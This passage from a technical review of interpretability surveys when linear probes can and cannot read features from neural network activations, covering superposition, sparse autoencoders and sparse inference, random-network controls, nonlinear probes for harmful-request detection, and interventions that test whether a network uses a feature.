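Nobody appears to have found an onion representation in a large transformer. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists this kind of representation only for a GRU. Csordás and colleagues suspected that it could also arise in transformers, but did not test them.

The most direct evidence on magnitude comes from Aparin and Gaintseva's *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked about as well with every activation vector scaled to the same length. Probes that received only the length performed close to chance.

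This shows that direction carries these particular concepts, but it doesn't rule out an onion representation. In the one-number example, the length of h is 11 when a and c are equal and 9 when they differ. A probe on length alone could detect whether they differ (their XOR), but would do no better than chance on a or c. The experiment also used concepts that linear probes can read well, so it was unlikely to reveal a feature that linear probes miss.

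The length of an activation vector does play some role in transformers. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the weekday ring as the two days became equally likely. Its average distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) likewise links the magnitudes of a model's final activations to confidence. Keeping only the sign of each value preserved 56% to 94% of four models' top-five accuracy. In these cases, a longer vector means more of the same feature, not a different one, so a linear probe can still read it.

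Transformers also have less need to store features by magnitude. They keep a separate activation vector for each token and can attend to earlier ones, so they don't have to compress a whole sequence into one state as a GRU does. They also normalise activation vectors before most steps, which removes differences in overall length. This wouldn't rule out every onion representation, because it preserves the ratios within a vector. If u and v are the vectors for two tokens, 10u + v still differs from u + 10v after normalisation.

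An onion is also useful only when the network needs its contents in a fixed order. State-space models, a newer family of language models that carry a compressed state from token to token, may be a better place to look for onions. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to understand these models, but did not test any.

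## Features in superposition: encoded linearly but not readable linearly

A linear probe can fail even when every feature has its own direction, if the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, so a weighted sum that reads one feature also picks up some of the others. Anthropic's 2022 paper calls this superposition.

The encoding is linear. If z lists the values of m features, and v₁ to v_m are their directions in a layer of d dimensions, then

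h = Wz = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m,

where the columns of W are the directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that h has this form. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from h. The second claim does not follow from the first.

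### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and lie at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. A probe that reads feature 1 along its own direction gives

v₁·h = z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃.

The last two terms are interference. This interference is harmless if only one feature is active, because that feature's probe gives the right value and the other two give negative numbers, which rectification sets to zero. With two active features, the values are wrong. For z = (0.6, 1, 0), the three probes give 0.1, 0.7 and −0.8.

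Other weights would not solve the problem. Suppose the features take values from 0 to 1, at most two are active at once, and a researcher wants to know whether z₁ is above 0.5. The answer is yes for (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1). Their activation vectors average to 0.6v₁ + ½(v₂ + v₃), which equals 0.1v₁ because the three directions sum to zero. This is also the activation vector for (0.1, 0, 0), where the answer is no. As in the bar network, a linear probe can't give two inputs a positive score and their average a negative one, so it gets at least one of the three wrong.

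Yet h contains enough information to recover all three values. Adding the same amount to z₁, z₂ and z₃ leaves h unchanged, and this is the only ambiguity. If at most two features are active and none can be negative, the smallest value must be zero, which settles the matter:

zᵢ = ⅔(vᵢ·h − the smallest of v₁·h, v₂·h and v₃·h).

In the example, subtracting −0.8 from each reading gives 0.9, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying these by two-thirds gives 0.6, 1 and 0. The only nonlinear step is finding the minimum. If all three features can be active, the ambiguity returns, because three equal values give h = 0, the same as no active features, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

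The cause is different, though. In the bar network nothing interfered, but "isolated bar" was itself a nonlinear combination of the bars. Here the researcher wants one of the values that the layer adds up, and a third dimension would be enough to make it linearly readable. Only the readout has to be nonlinear. (The code h = 10a + c in the previous section is also linear, but both of its values are always active, so knowing that few features are active doesn't help.)

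Whether a probe fails also depends on whether it must estimate a feature's value or only detect whether the feature is on. If the three features are either on or off, with at most two on, then v₁·h is at least 0.5 when feature 1 is on and at most 0 when it is off, so a threshold of 0.25 detects it perfectly. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension as h = z₁ − z₂. A linear regression accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, a rectified readout accounts for 99% of the variance. But a threshold of 0.5 on h correctly detects whether feature 1 is on unless both features are on, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. A poor regression score therefore doesn't mean that a yes-or-no probe would fail.

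### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

When at most k of a layer's m features are active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder to recover every such z exactly, given suitable random feature directions. This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the z whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h.

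Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs many more dimensions than a nonlinear one. They require one set of directions and one set of probes to recover each of m features to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. On the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly with the square of k, but for a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

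The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the dot products between feature directions have the same sign. If any two directions have a dot product of at most μ, then k active features can shift a probe's reading by up to kμ. Keeping this shift below ε requires μ = ε/k. Random directions have dot products this small only when d is at least on the order of (log m)/μ², which is k²(log m)/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe can point away from its own feature's direction, as long as it is nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every probe is also nearly at right angles to its own feature. Their proof shows that with too few dimensions, any sufficiently large group of features contains two that interfere. Interference is then so common that some probe overlaps with at least 2k other features by more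 than ε/k each. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and when k of the corresponding features are active together, the probe is off by more than ε.

Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly helps. Suppose the probe passes w·h + b through an increasing function, and its output is positive exactly when a feature is on. Because the function preserves order, w·h must be higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it. A linear probe with the right threshold would therefore do as well. The same limit applies to each unit in the network's next layer, which also applies an activation function to a weighted sum.

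Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. By the formulas, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

The figures are rough because both formulas omit a constant factor. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice what the formula gives. The lower bound for linear recovery of values also applies only if ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 here, larger than any feature's value. A second theorem, for on-or-off features, requires only that k be less than √m, which is true here, but its constant is also unknown. The 20,000 figure therefore shows how quickly the requirement grows, but it is not a proven minimum.

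### The worst case and the typical case

The worst case may be rare. When k overlaps have random signs they mostly cancel, so their sum is on the order of √k·μ instead of kμ, and the k² in the derivation above becomes k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound of this kind. Without noise, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

then all m probes are accurate to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

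Garg and colleagues require a single choice of directions and probes to work for every combination of k features. Vompa's theorem instead fixes one combination, draws the directions at random, and limits the chance that the draw fails for that combination. Even if this chance is at most 1% for each combination, different draws can fail on different combinations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single draw works for all of them. A million features form about 10^442 combinations of 100, so a network that fails on 1% of them still fails on about 10^440.

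Vompa also assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa acknowledges that a trained network's directions need not be uniform, and that the connection to language models is speculative.

The constants matter here too. For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, not far below 20,000. The number is this high because all million probes have to be accurate at once.

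Reading a single feature takes far fewer dimensions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and random feature directions, with 100 features active at a value of 1. The interference on one probe then has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16, so when its feature is inactive, the probe's output still exceeds a threshold of 0.5 on about 0.07% of inputs. The probe would score almost perfectly on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But if all features are equally common, each is active on only 0.01% of inputs, so about seven out of eight positive results in ordinary use would be false.

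### Sparse autoencoders and sparse inference

Sparse autoencoders try to find a network's features without labels. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a code c, typically

c = max(0, Eh + e),

where E is a matrix of weights and e a list of constants. Each entry of the code is a latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as Dc (plus a constant). The columns of D are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts both parts so that Dc is close to h while few latents are active, either by penalising active latents or by keeping only the largest ones, as a "TopK" autoencoder does. Ideally, each latent ends up tracking one feature, and its column is that feature's direction.

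The encoder computes the code in a single step from weighted sums of h. Vompa therefore argues that standard sparse autoencoders face the same limits as linear probes. In the three-feature example, an encoder that used the true directions and kept the two largest readings would find the right features but output values of 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 0.6 and 1.

Per-input sparse inference avoids the single-step encoder. For each h, it looks for the code that minimises

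½|h − Dc|² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

where λ sets the cost of using more features. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this, starts with an empty code, compares Dc with h, adjusts every entry to reduce the difference, shrinks the entries towards zero, and repeats this 100 times or more. The repetition lets the algorithm correct one feature's value for interference from the others. FISTA needs a dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned one by alternating between finding codes and updating the directions.

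Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a similar iterative procedure over several layers, so a network could use features that no single linear unit reads accurately. How far language models do this is unknown.

### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested each method on feature combinations that were missing from the training data. In the simplest version, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. The task is again to tell whether z₁ is above 0.5.

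With the three directions at 120°, a linear probe can detect perfectly in training whether z₁ is above 0.5. Weights at right angles to v₂ cancel feature 2 and give a score proportional to z₁ − z₃, so the probe can output yes when z₁ − z₃ is above 0.5. Subtracting z₃ causes no errors in training because features 1 and 3 never occur together. In the test, the probe misses every input where z₁ is above 0.5 but z₁ − z₃ is not. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, compared with 50% for a probe that always outputs no. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for a range of angles and also find that every error is a miss, which would be worse than a false alarm if feature 1 stood for something dangerous.

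They then ran simulations with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. FISTA, given the true directions, was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of features, so the layer always contained enough information.

With learned directions, the results depended on the number of features. For up to 500 features, FISTA reached 92% and the linear probe 83%. In a separate test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, FISTA scored 88% and the probe 68%. With thousands of features, FISTA learned poor directions and fell behind the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, and in the 100-feature test they did worse than the probe regardless of the amount of training data.

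### Why the learned directions were the bottleneck

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its encoder finds the wrong code or because its dictionary has the wrong directions. To tell which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary, replaced its encoder with FISTA, and measured how well the recovered values correlated with the true ones. For most autoencoders, the average correlation was between 0.15 and 0.4 with either the original encoder or FISTA. FISTA with its own learned dictionary averaged 0.75 to 0.95, but this fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

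The dictionaries had the wrong directions, but their lengths were not the problem. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions (1 for a perfect match) ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across autoencoders. TopK autoencoders came closest with 100 features, but with 5,000 neither they nor the alternating method found the right directions.

An autoencoder can rebuild h accurately without finding the true directions, because for any invertible matrix M, the directions WM with the values M⁻¹z produce exactly the same h as W with z. Only the requirement that few features be active favours the true directions, but two of the autoencoder types activated about 90% of their latents when 10 of the 100 features were active. TopK autoencoders limit the number of active latents, which probably explains their better dictionaries. The penalty on active latents was small (10⁻⁴), so a larger one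 might have improved the other types.

The encoder still causes part of the problem. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues call it the main cause and report that per-input inference helps substantially with an autoencoder's own dictionary. The full paper's experiments support a weaker claim. With 5,000 features and a well-chosen λ, FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary.

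A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem either. With an added layer, the encoder in the three-feature example recovered the values for the training pairs almost perfectly, but it decoded the new pair, features 1 and 3, as one of the training pairs.

### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets with labels such as a person's profession, a review's sentiment or a text's language. They trained separate linear classifiers on the raw activations, the autoencoder's codes and FISTA's codes. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

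| Model | Raw activations (linear probe) | Sparse autoencoder | FISTA with learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points in both models, and on Pythia this was about the size of the uncertainty in the probe's score. The tests didn't include new combinations of features, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. The results show that per-input inference is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but they don't show that linear probes miss anything in these models.

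Vompa tested repeated refinement of an autoencoder's code and found that the benefit depends on the model. In the image model CLIP, 16 rounds raised the share of variance that the autoencoder reproduced from 70% to 76%. In the language model Qwen3-4B, the share was already 99.9% and did not improve. Replacing Qwen's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.10 without refinement and by 0.13 with 16 rounds. Matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts it before choosing the next, raised the loss by only 0.04.

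### A case where linear probes did better

A linear probe can succeed where a sparse autoencoder fails. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that reads five to eight facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" and answers a question about one of them. To find the right fact, the network has to match both the person and the relation. A linear probe identified with 100% accuracy which of 1,000 person-relation pairs a fact contained.

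The vector for each pair was almost exactly the sum of a vector for the person, a vector for the relation and a constant. This sum accounted for 99.8% of the variance between pairs. A linear probe works because it can add a score for the person to a score for the relation, and the correct pair has the highest total.

*Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's account of the same work, reports that the autoencoder had 1,024 latents and reproduced 99.7% of the variance after the first layer. For each pair, the researchers looked for the latent that best identified it and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 for a latent that is active for that pair and no other. The average score was 0.195 for pairs and 0.958 for the facts' answers, such as "Paris".

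The low score is partly a matter of definition, because the network adds a person vector and a relation vector, and a good dictionary should contain those parts instead of 1,000 pairs. But the autoencoder didn't recover the parts cleanly either. Even at the output of the attention head that carries them, its scores averaged 0.585 for the person and 0.778 for the relation. The network used this information. When the researchers moved the matching vector to another fact and corrupted the original, the network gave the other fact's answer.

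### Correlated features

Most of this theory treats interference as noise, but it can help if features tend to occur together. Suppose the values in the three-feature example always add up to 1. Then

zᵢ = ⅔(vᵢ·h) + ⅓,

and linear probes read all three values exactly, although there are still only two dimensions. The other features' contributions to a probe now carry information about the feature it reads.

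*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in autoencoders trained on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild it. Words that often occur together ended up with similar directions, so "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". The months formed a ring, as they do in language models, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

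This arrangement was most common when the compression was severe or when training penalised large weights. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions placed the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs and used rectification to remove the interference, as in the one-dimensional example above.

Linear probes may therefore work better on ordinary text than the theory of random directions predicts, but they rely on the usual correlations. If the three values add up to 2 instead of 1, the formula above underestimates each of them by ⅓. Vompa's example of an unusual combination is "Christmas in July", where a probe for Christmas would lose the help it normally gets from December.

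## Random networks, nonlinear probes and what a probe score proves

A nonlinear decoder could read most of the features that linear probes missed in the examples so far. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned to compute the feature. A strong probe may itself compute the feature, and even a linear probe can read some properties from a network with random weights.

### What a random network makes readable

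In the small bar network, a linear probe on the pixels could not detect an isolated bar until it also had the rectified unit g. Many other units would have worked as well. Take the unit

max(0, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + c),

with all four numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and give it to the probe along with the three pixels. The unit is useless only if the sum inside it has the same sign for all five images, because it then adds nothing that a weighted sum of pixels can't supply. The probability of this is below 15/32. (For a given positive c, the sums for the three single bars are all positive with probability Φ(c)³, where Φ(c) is the chance that a standard normal number is below c. Averaging over c gives 15/64, and the all-negative case is equally likely.) One random unit therefore makes "isolated bar" linearly readable more than half the time, and ten random units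 fail less than once in 1,900 attempts.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply a general version of this argument to probes. Each random unit bends the input in a different place, so a wide random layer gives a linear probe a large stock of nonlinear functions to add up. Let f(x) be the activation vector of such a layer and z(x) the property. If z is smooth enough, in a sense that depends on the type of unit, then for any error ε, a sufficiently wide layer almost certainly has probe weights W with

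E|W f(x) − z(x)|² ≤ ε.

This guarantees that good weights exist, but the layer may have to be impractically wide, and a researcher may not be able to find the weights from a limited number of examples. The 512 random units in each layer of the untrained Othello-GPT did not make the board readable. The colour of a disc is far from smooth, because a single move can change it abruptly.

A random network of modest width can be enough for a linear probe to recover a simple property. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the property is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 cosines with random frequencies turns the pair into an input, and a two-layer rectified network maps this input to a layer of adjustable width. With random weights, a linear probe recovers the pair almost perfectly once the layer has about 100 units, and training the network improves recovery very little.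 However, this set-up favours the random network because the cosines are themselves random features, so a linear probe could probably read the pair directly from the input.

### Predicting the layer from the property

To distinguish the random layer from the trained one, Kutluozen's group reversed the probe and predicted the layer from the property. The reverse score is

R²_rev = (variance of the layer that is linear in the property) / (total variance of the layer).

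Suppose two of a layer's ten units carry the two numbers, the other eight vary independently of them, and all ten have the same variance. A linear probe recovers the numbers perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 2/10.

In the simulation, the random network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Two other networks, each with 1,024 units, were trained to output the pair. Reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it, and both had a forward R² of 1.000. The difference probably arises because reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so the penalty pushes the two numbers into the directions where the layer varies most.

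The group proposes two more diagnostics. One measures how close the layer's leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, are to being linear in the property. The other tests a probe under a different condition from the one it was trained under. A layer that scores well on all three diagnostics is close to what they call a linear world model, in which the property accounts for most of the layer's variance.

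They then tested DINOv3, an image model trained on unlabelled images, on drawings of four people and two animals. They drew each scene in two visual styles, using the same 12 position coordinates for both. The table compares the pretrained model to one with the same architecture but random weights.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
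| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The forward comparison depends on the probe's penalty on large weights. All these probes used a fixed penalty, which puts the random network at a disadvantage because its features have less variance. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the random network's forward R² to 0.66.

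A reverse R² of 0.18 is also better than it looks, because 12 coordinates can explain at most as much variance as the 12 leading principal components, which explained 61% in one of the styles. In that style, the pretrained model reached 35% of this maximum and the random one 5%. The transfer result is weaker than the correlations suggest, because correlation ignores errors of scale. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output for the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

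The pretrained model doesn't always have the higher reverse score. On two standard sets of synthetic images, it had a higher forward score than the random network but a lower reverse score, because the random network's activations varied in only a few directions and the image properties accounted for much of that variation. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26).

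A network can therefore compute a property and still get a low reverse score for it. For example, a perfect bar cell among 1,000 equally variable units would contribute only 0.1% of the layer's variance. Kutluozen's group acknowledges that the reverse score underrates rare features, features in superposition and features on curves, which include many of those in the earlier sections.

### Where stronger probes help

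Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested nonlinear probes on a practical task, the detection of harmful requests to a language model. Their probe is a polynomial in the activation vector h, averaged over the words of the request:

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. A second-degree term squares a weighted sum, as the energy model of a complex cell does. The researchers train one degree at a time and keep the lower ones fixed, so a user can stop after the linear part when its answer is clear and compute the higher terms only for doubtful requests.

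The data came from WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples, many of them written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed requests and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 100. The bilinear probe uses only second-degree terms, and the MLP is a small neural network about the same size as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
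|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on every model by 0.04 to 1.35 points, or at most a few dozen requests on a test set of this size. Most of what a probe needs for this task is therefore linearly readable. The gains were larger for some categories of harm, with up to 10% higher accuracy in some models, so a developer who cares about one of those categories could have good reason to use the polynomial.

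Oldfield and colleagues also point out that the second-degree terms show how much each pair of neurons contributed to a decision. In practice, each pair contributes very little. When a prompt asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the pairs they highlight as raising it most added 0.005 each.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) found that stronger probes did worse than linear ones. The study probed six language models for markers of gender, race, religion and age, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". A fraction α of the sentences contained a marker, and the rest were neutral sentences with random labels. Six models, four kinds of marker and three values of α (0.1, 0.3 and 1) gave 72 settings, each with 300 sentences.

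A kernel method, which compares each input with stored examples, had a median AUROC 0.068 lower than a linear probe's. A small neural network's was 0.015 lower. The kernel method never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, but the neural network did in four settings, by up to 0.035.

The design left little room for a stronger probe to win. In a third of the settings every sentence had a marker, and linear probes were already almost perfect. In the others, the random labels limited every probe. In a random pair of one positive and one negative example, both sentences are neutral with probability (1 − α)², and then even a probe that recognises every marker can only guess which to rank higher. The maximum AUROC is therefore

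1 − ½(1 − α)².

For α = 0.3 this is 0.755, and the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The result shows that a nonlinear probe can do worse than a linear one when data is scarce and the property is easy to read linearly, but it isn't evidence about features like bar cells.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the amount of data, since one had hundreds of times as many training examples as the other. Probes with more coefficients also generally need more data to avoid overfitting. A full second-degree probe has about 8.4 million coefficients on 4,096 activations, and 1,891 even on the 60 scores that Lee and Kondor used to test subject–verb agreement. In that test, it fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 0.82 to 0.87 on new data. A probe with a single product of two weighted sums plus a linear part scored about 8 percentage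 points higher. A nonlinear probe with the right restriction can therefore do better than both a linear probe and a more flexible one.

### Removed linearly, recovered nonlinearly

A nonlinear probe can also recover information that a researcher thought was gone. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. To find out what these networks represent about a molecule's shape, Steier first removed information about its composition (the share of each element and the number of atoms). Steier did this by fitting a linear regression from composition to the activations and subtracting its predictions.

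As a check, Steier then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Ridge regression, a linear method, gave an R² of about zero for all six models, while ensembles of decision trees gave 0.68 to 0.95.

A single unit can produce this result. Suppose half of the molecules contain no nitrogen atoms, a quarter contain one and a quarter contain two, and a unit gives 1 for two nitrogen atoms and 0 otherwise. The linear regression of the unit on the number of atoms predicts −1/11, 4/11 and 9/11, which leaves these remainders:

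| Nitrogen atoms | Unit | Linear prediction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/11 | 1/11 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/11 | −4/11 |
| 2 | 1 | 9/11 | 2/11 |

The remainder is uncorrelated with the number of atoms, so a linear probe gets an R² of 0. But the remainder is different in each row, so a decision tree can read the number of atoms exactly.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for activations after such a removal. The scores would be misleading as a measure of how much the networks represent about shape, but they reflect real information that the linear removal left in the activations. The ridge result is weak evidence about the networks. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, so subtracting a linear regression on those shares guarantees a score near zero whatever the layer contains. Anyone who removes a sensitive attribute from a model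 in this way and checks the result with a linear probe will also get a score near zero, even if traces of the attribute remain.

Steier's better test holds composition fixed instead of subtracting it. It uses pairs of isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier had to predict which isomer in each pair has the larger gap between two of its electron energy levels. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 94.6% across the networks. Since composition can't distinguish isomers, this is direct evidence that the activations carry information about structure.

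### Controls for a high score

One control trains the probe on random labels to test how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

Random labels can also reveal flaws in the statistics. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on simulated data with no signal. When they treated five repeats on different splits of the same data as independent experiments, 22% to 37% of the tests came out positive instead of the intended 5%. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 2% to 4%.

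A random network could pass this control, because its features help a probe predict a smooth property of new inputs but not arbitrary labels, so the researcher also has to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Lee and Kondor made a similar comparison. They trained safety probes on one language model and transferred them to others without new labels. On Mistral-7B, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.97 for five concepts. On a randomly initialised model, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for four of them, but 0.63 for harmful content, where even the original probe reached only 0.79. For harmful content, the probe therefore got a good part of its score above chance without any training of the receiving network.

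To compare types of probe fairly, a researcher has to match their capacity. Oldfield's group gave the polynomial and the neural network similar numbers of parameters. The polynomial families that Lee and Kondor recommend let researchers raise capacity one degree at a time and report the lowest degree that works. In one of their tests, 2N points lie around a circle with alternating labels, so N = 2 gives XOR. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times around a circle, which is too few for 2N alternations. Probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance for every N from 2 to 8, while probes of degree N were almost perfect. Reporting that a feature is "readable at degree 2 but not at degree 1" is more informative than reporting that a neural network succeeded where a linear probe failed.

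Some ways of simplifying a polynomial probe make its performance depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. Lee and Kondor limited one second-degree probe to 50 products of individual activations. When they stretched and rotated the activation space but kept the choice of products from the original coordinates, the probe's average R² fell to −18.3. Limiting the number of products of weighted sums avoids this problem, because a weighted sum of activations is still a weighted sum after the coordinates change. Their argument for requiring probes to be stable under such changes relies on a property of a network's last layer, and they note that earlier layers may need other families of probe.

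Another control is to test the probes on new kinds of input. For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on examples held out from WildGuardMix's training set. On the separate test set, its lead was only 0.04 points, and both probes scored at least ten points lower. For Llama-3.2-3B, the polynomial probe kept more than half of its 2.08-point lead on the test set.

A probe may also respond to something that only resembles its target. Hai and Li trained gender probes without any neutral sentences, then applied them to neutral sentences about occupations. The probes separated jobs held mostly by men from jobs held mostly by women with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, so a "gender" score on such a sentence partly reflects a stereotype about the job.

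### Low scores from small samples

A low score may mean only that the test was too small. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUROC on new data varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is compatible both with no information and with a good deal of it.

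Hai and Li use this formula to calculate how many sentences must contain a marker before a test can detect it. With 300 sentences, even an ideal probe has only a 50% chance of detecting a marker that appears in about 5.5% of them. On simulated data, real probes needed two to two and a half times as many marked sentences as the formula predicts. Below this limit, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

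The same caution applies to searching for bar cells when isolated bars are rare. If a probe fails, the researcher should first check that the same probe, with the same number of examples, can detect a bar cell's output artificially added to the layer.

### Readable and used

Even a perfect score that passes every control does not show that the network uses the property. A layer with three rectified units illustrates the difference. The input x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the units are

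r₀ = max(0, x), r₁ = max(0, x − 1) and r₂ = max(0, x − 2).

The network's output is r₀ + 2r₁ + 2r₂, which equals x². A linear probe with weights (1, −2, 2) on the same units detects whether x is odd.

| x | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | Output | Probe for "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The probe is right every time, but the network doesn't use "odd" as a separate feature. At x = 2, adding (0.5, −0.25, 0) to the three units raises the probe's reading from 0 to 1 but leaves the network's output at 4.

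Only an intervention of this kind can settle the question, and its result depends on the direction in which the units are moved. If a researcher moves them along the probe's own weights until the reading reaches 1, the output rises from 4 to 4.11, because those weights overlap slightly with the output weights. A researcher who counted any change in the output as evidence would wrongly conclude that the network uses "odd". A convincing intervention changes the output in the specific way that the property predicts, as when a change to one disc gave Othello-GPT the legal moves of the altered board. An intervention can also mislead by putting a network in a state that it never normally reaches, where a large network may behave strangely. Here, no value of x produces the units (2.5, 0.75, 0).

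*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* compares probing with interventions. The models it tests are given a description of someone who turns left or right several times in a room and sees an object after each turn. They must name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before. In most layers, linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 49% of the questions correctly. The prompt states the direction and angle, so the model unsurprisingly carries them. The person's final direction, which the model has to work out, was much harder to read. It became easier to read over the first 20 layers and harder over the last eight.

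To find out which attention heads determine the answer, the researchers used activation patching on one head at a time. The altered prompt reversed the last turn, and the other heads stayed fixed. They measured the effect as

(L_patched − L_original) / (L_altered − L_original),

where L is the score of the original answer minus that of the altered one. This is 0 if the head makes no difference and 1 if it accounts for the whole change. Only a few heads had much effect, mainly in the last eight layers. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers disabled these heads but stayed stable when they disabled random ones. Disabling one head that attends to the word "unknown" cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%.

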